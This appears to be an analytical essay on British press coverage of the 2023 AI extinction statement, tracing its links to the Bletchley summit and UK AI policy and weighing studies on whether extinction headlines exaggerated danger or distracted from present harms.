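Geneva Abdul wrote the Guardian's report. An early text, Abdul (2023), *Hundreds of tech leaders call for world to treat AI as danger*, described that danger as "on par with pandemics and nuclear war". This wording again implies that the dangers are equal, whereas the statement called for reducing AI risk to be a priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The headline on the Guardian's website, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*, is closer to what the signatories wrote.

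The only person Abdul interviewed in that early text was Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, who had signed the statement. He told her that it was "remarkable that so many people signed", and took this as a sign that researchers were coming to see existential risk as a real concern. He also supplied some of the reasoning that the statement lacks. He feared that AI would make engineered pandemics and arms races worse, and that it might become a rival to humanity, like "a sort of invasive species that we've designed". But Osborne was poorly placed to judge the importance of a statement he had signed, and Abdul quoted nobody who doubted it mattered.

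Her background paragraphs are less precise than the interview. She wrote of "existential fears" that AI could affect job markets and spread disinformation, which are serious harms but do not threaten humanity's survival. She also wrote that Hinton had quit Google "citing its 'existential risk'", although he had given his age and his wish to speak freely as reasons. Within five days of the newspaper's doubtful headline of 25 May, she repeated as fact its claim that No 10 had acknowledged the risk "for the first time".

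Other outlets gave readers more reason for doubt. In the New York Times, Roose mentioned the view that AI was still too immature to threaten humanity, but did not name anyone who held it. He wrote that researchers who predict disaster "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported a technology writer's complaint that the centre's funding was opaque, and raised the possibility that the warnings served as marketing. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted two critics, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford.

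The Guardian published a critic the same day, but in a separate opinion column by the digital rights activist Samantha Floreani. Many people in 2023 read newspapers by following links to individual stories, and anyone who read only the news story would have seen one side.

### From Bletchley to an unwritten law

Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports. On 5 June his adviser Matt Clifford explained it on television. He distinguished existing risks, such as help with making biological weapons, from the risk he thought the signatories meant, the creation of "an intelligence that is greater than humans" (The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023)). Two days later the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to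 export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the prime minister into action.

Government policy changed over the summer, when Sunak announced the summit and turned the taskforce from promoting large AI models towards making them safe. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to run the taskforce. In October the government published its own analysis of the risks. Its scientists judged an existential threat "highly unlikely" but said they lacked enough evidence to rule one out, according to City A.M.'s *No10*.

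In his 26 October speech, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK Government, 2023), Sunak warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement in full, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk. The Guardian's headline had reported this acknowledgement five months earlier, before he had made it.

He said the answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand (The Independent). He also said that companies should not be left to assess their own work. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a government without legal powers can test a company's model only if the company agrees. In an editorial in the week of the summit, The Guardian (2023) called the threat "too grave" for his light-touch approach and pointed out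 that the US and the EU were already acting.

The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre. The United States, China and the European Union were among 29 signatories of a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing models and commissioned a regular scientific report. Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected such a body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that it moved as quickly as a start-up.

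The Guardian's articles may have made existential risk harder for ministers to avoid, but there is stronger evidence for other influences on government decisions. The taskforce existed before Hinton left Google, and a House of Lords committee had suggested a global AI summit in London as early as 2018. Ritchie and colleagues also report that the three chief executives, when they met Sunak privately in May, argued that Britain could lead such a summit. That links their meeting to the decision more clearly than any newspaper story. The extinction statement probably had some influence too, because Sunak shared it and later quoted it to justify his policy.

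The warnings and the summit did little to change Sunak's position on legislation. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but it kept the white paper's approach. Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A year later it had not passed such a law. Ritchie and colleagues think the party may have feared losing American investment. Peter Kyle, who had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" while in opposition, was by then technology secretary. He said that dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation called for "humility".

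The institute outlasted the government that founded it and is now called the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues describe its original task as evaluating advanced models so that rapid progress in AI would not take Britain by surprise. Such tests let it warn ministers about a dangerous model, but they don't give it the power to stop the model's release.

The nearest successor to the extinction statement came from employees of AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the signatories of 2023, they made a specific request of a particular government, one with far more direct influence over the leading companies than the British government has.

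## Did the coverage exaggerate the danger or hide present harms?

Some critics of newspapers' AI coverage in spring 2023 thought it exaggerated the danger. Others made the distraction argument, that talk of AI causing extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Coverage can do one without the other. For example, a newspaper might describe a remote danger soberly but still give it the space that a story about biased recruitment software needed.

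### Counting the headlines

In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The most common theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37%. The monthly number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May, and the Guardian's count rose from 7 to 29.

The Guardian published 97 of the 671 headlines, which leaves 574 at all other outlets. Of the 248 danger headlines, 31 were the Guardian's and the other 217 were not. The same subtraction works for the other themes:

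| Theme | Guardian (97) | All other outlets (574) |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 31 (32%) | 217 (38%) |
| Explanation | 36 (37%) | 137 (24%) |
| Failures and misuse | 14 (14%) | 63 (11%) |
| Positive uses | 5 (5%) | 84 (15%) |
| Experiments and humour | 11 (11%) | 41 (7%) |
| Unclassified | 0 (0%) | 32 (6%) |

At the other outlets' rates, the Guardian would have run about 37 danger headlines instead of 31, and about 14 positive headlines instead of five. The difference in danger headlines is small enough that another pair of readers sorting the same list might not have found it. The lack of positive headlines is more striking. Guardian readers saw less alarm than readers of The Times, where 47% of the headlines were about danger, but they also saw very little about how AI might benefit them.

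These figures don't show how many of the Guardian's 31 headlines were about human extinction, because "impending danger" covers both Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about robots taking a quarter of jobs. It is possible to separate the two, since *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media around the world, gives existential threats their own category. Roe and Perkins also stopped collecting headlines on the day the extinction statement appeared, and they looked only at headlines, which can be more alarming than the articles themselves.

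Roe and Perkins also give the rise in headlines as five-fold in one place and three-fold in another, though the monthly counts support the larger figure. More seriously, their table of themes shows no headlines from The Times about AI's failures, yet they quote one as an example of that theme. The breakdown by newspaper is therefore less reliable than the totals.

Even a perfect count could not show that newspapers exaggerated, because that depends on how large the danger is. Roe and Perkins object that imminent destruction is not an accurate assessment of the risks, but the experts in the Guardian's main stories had mostly not predicted anything imminent. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as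 human extinction. By that measure, it is not an exaggeration to report in a headline that experts want the risk of extinction to be a global priority. The Guardian's clearest exaggerations that month were in the details, as when it turned Hinton's guess about when smarter machines would arrive into a warning that civilisation might end within 20 years.

### More warnings, and vaguer ones

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied the full text of 5,846 articles published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Guardian's. Software labelled every sentence that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

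The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. The share containing some language of danger rose much less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. The sites therefore went from about 50 such articles a month to almost 380. Most of that increase would have happened even if the tone had not changed, because editors were running so many more stories about AI.

The tone did change, however. Two members of the team read 400 of the sentences that contained danger language. In those published before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger about a third of the time, and otherwise it was neutral or helped against some other threat. In those published afterwards, it was the source about two-thirds of the time. Much of the shift came from sentences about particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from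 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

This vagueness is a more justified complaint than exaggeration, because readers cannot judge a danger that nobody describes. The Guardian's 30 May report on the extinction statement was vague in this way, listing job losses and disinformation among "existential fears".

Coverage of superhuman machines accounts for little of the change. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence made up about 1.9% of the total both before and after ChatGPT, although their number rose from 15 to 100. This share is an imperfect measure of talk about extinction, since a journalist can discuss extinction without using the term "artificial general intelligence". Ryazanov and colleagues also combined all 18 sites, so their results describe the news that people were reading in general, not the Guardian in particular.

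The British press had discussed existential risk from AI well before May 2023. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database for articles that mentioned both and found about 200 in Britain since 2007. In 2016 the Guardian quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom comparing humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". A year later it reported that some people thought AI's destructive potential was vast, but that it was also thought to be distant. By May 2023 that reassurance had largely gone, and scientists like Hinton were saying they had changed their minds about the timing.

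Even recent studies of news coverage mostly describe this period or an earlier one. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, published in the year to June 2022. They found that the tone was cautious overall, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. In May 2023 developers were among those raising the alarm, which suggests that they can also make coverage more anxious.

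João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had claimed, but frequent comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães mainly criticised journalists for serving the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and thought they should have given more space to people who wanted to resist it. Some of the Guardian's coverage fits his criticism. Hinton told the Guardian that Google had no choice but to match its rivals, and the ministers it reported on disagreed about how to regulate AI but not about whether Britain should have it.

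### The distraction argument

The best-known statement of the distraction argument is a 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, in which the journal's editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued much the same in Scientific American. Critics like them point to biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and add that speculation about the future benefits technology companies. The worry predates ChatGPT, and Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who were concerned that misguided fears about AI would send resources in unproductive directions.

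The distant danger makes a better story, which gives newspapers a reason to prefer it. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid thought experiments in books about superintelligence make the subject "a very easy thing to talk about". The expert added that the risk that is easiest to describe may not be the greatest.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must first cause something else, such as more investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives, and that must then take attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. The argument is stronger for executives. If they resist regulation and ask to regulate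 themselves, their prominence could well distract from present harms, and critics already suspected Altman of asking for rules that suited OpenAI.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on cause and effect, is that a disaster that would kill everyone deserves some attention even if it is unlikely and other harms are already happening. This shows that newspapers were right to cover extinction, but not that they gave it the right amount of space.

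The Guardian did not ignore present harms. Headlines about failures and misuse made up 14% of its total, a slightly higher share than at other outlets. That theme includes chatbots giving wrong answers, though, so the figure is poor evidence of how well the paper covered harms such as discrimination. The first Hinton story is a clearer example, because its headline mentioned the danger of misinformation but not the threat to humanity. In that case the nearer danger obscured the more distant one, although Hinton had not presented them as competing concerns.

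### Timnit Gebru and Google

The strongest case for the distraction argument concerns who gets heard. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team when she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their racial, gender and Western biases and the large carbon emissions from the computing they needed. Google wanted her and her co-authors to retract the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru refused, and Google pushed her out in December 2020 (Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*). In an interview that month with MIT Technology Review (2020), she compared her position to being shot at while other people tried to "stop you from screaming".

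Hinton, by contrast, left by choice, and the White House soon asked to speak to him. Google had tried to suppress a paper about the faults of existing language models, but it let Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, sign a warning that future AI might kill everyone. A company can more easily tolerate a warning about future AI, because customers don't learn from it that something is wrong with the product they are using.

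But Gebru's case also weakens the distraction argument. Google resisted her criticism more than two years before extinction became a major news story, so it did not need that story as a distraction. The British white paper had likewise left discrimination to existing regulators before any of the month's warnings appeared. Present harms were getting too little attention for other reasons, including the cost to companies of fixing them, and those reasons would have remained even with less talk of extinction.

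### What the headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

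Participants were assigned to four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each through five headlines with their opening lines, while the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

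The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings, relative to those of people who had read nothing. The first two rows use a five-point scale and the last two use a ten-point scale.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | +0.12 |
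| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first row is a dependable result. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely some are to look impressive by chance. After they corrected for this, the two figures in the first row remained statistically significant, as did the +0.18 in the second. Reading a few headlines about extinction therefore made people slightly more inclined to believe AI could cause it. In every group, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so.

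The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated present harms as less serious. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably chance. But only the second experiment had British participants, and the third was entirely American, so there is still some doubt about British readers, who matter most for the Guardian.

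Supporters of taking existential risk seriously have emphasized this research. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

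Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured people's opinions just after they read five headlines, whereas readers in May 2023 saw such stories for weeks. The participants also already had opinions about bias and job losses, which may have come partly from years of reading about them. If newspapers replaced coverage of those harms with stories about extinction, concern about them might fade slowly, and an experiment lasting a few minutes would not detect it.

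Hoes and Gilardi also did not study the people who decide what gets attention, such as editors with a limited number of reporters, funders with fixed budgets, and ministers who can hold only so many summits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the research, and concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but don't settle what happens inside institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by comparing how newspapers, research funders and government departments divided their time and money before and after May 2023.

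### Concern without much action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that extinction stories are not good at holding people's attention, which suggests that they don't crowd out other worries. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the messages at random, and people picked the ones that would most and least persuade them to act, for example by signing a petition.

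Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it higher, at fourth out of six.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so the theme that came last might still persuade many people. The result may also depend on how well the team wrote its three messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public in favour of regulating AI, so they were testing campaign slogans rather than news stories. Even so, a subject that people find so unpersuasive seems unlikely to stop them thinking about jobs and children.

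Opinion polls suggest that people can worry about losing control of AI without treating it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about it, a share that has held steady. In June 2025 the team surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain. Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

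Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches. They describe the extinction statement as probably the most successful attempt to draw public attention to existential risk, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after it. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Reports of harm that had already happened to identified people did more to interest the public in regulation than the warnings of 2023 had.

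The warnings had more effect on politicians like Sunak, although there was little sign that voters were demanding action. If the coverage distracted anyone from present harms, it was more likely ministers and their advisers than the Guardian's readers.
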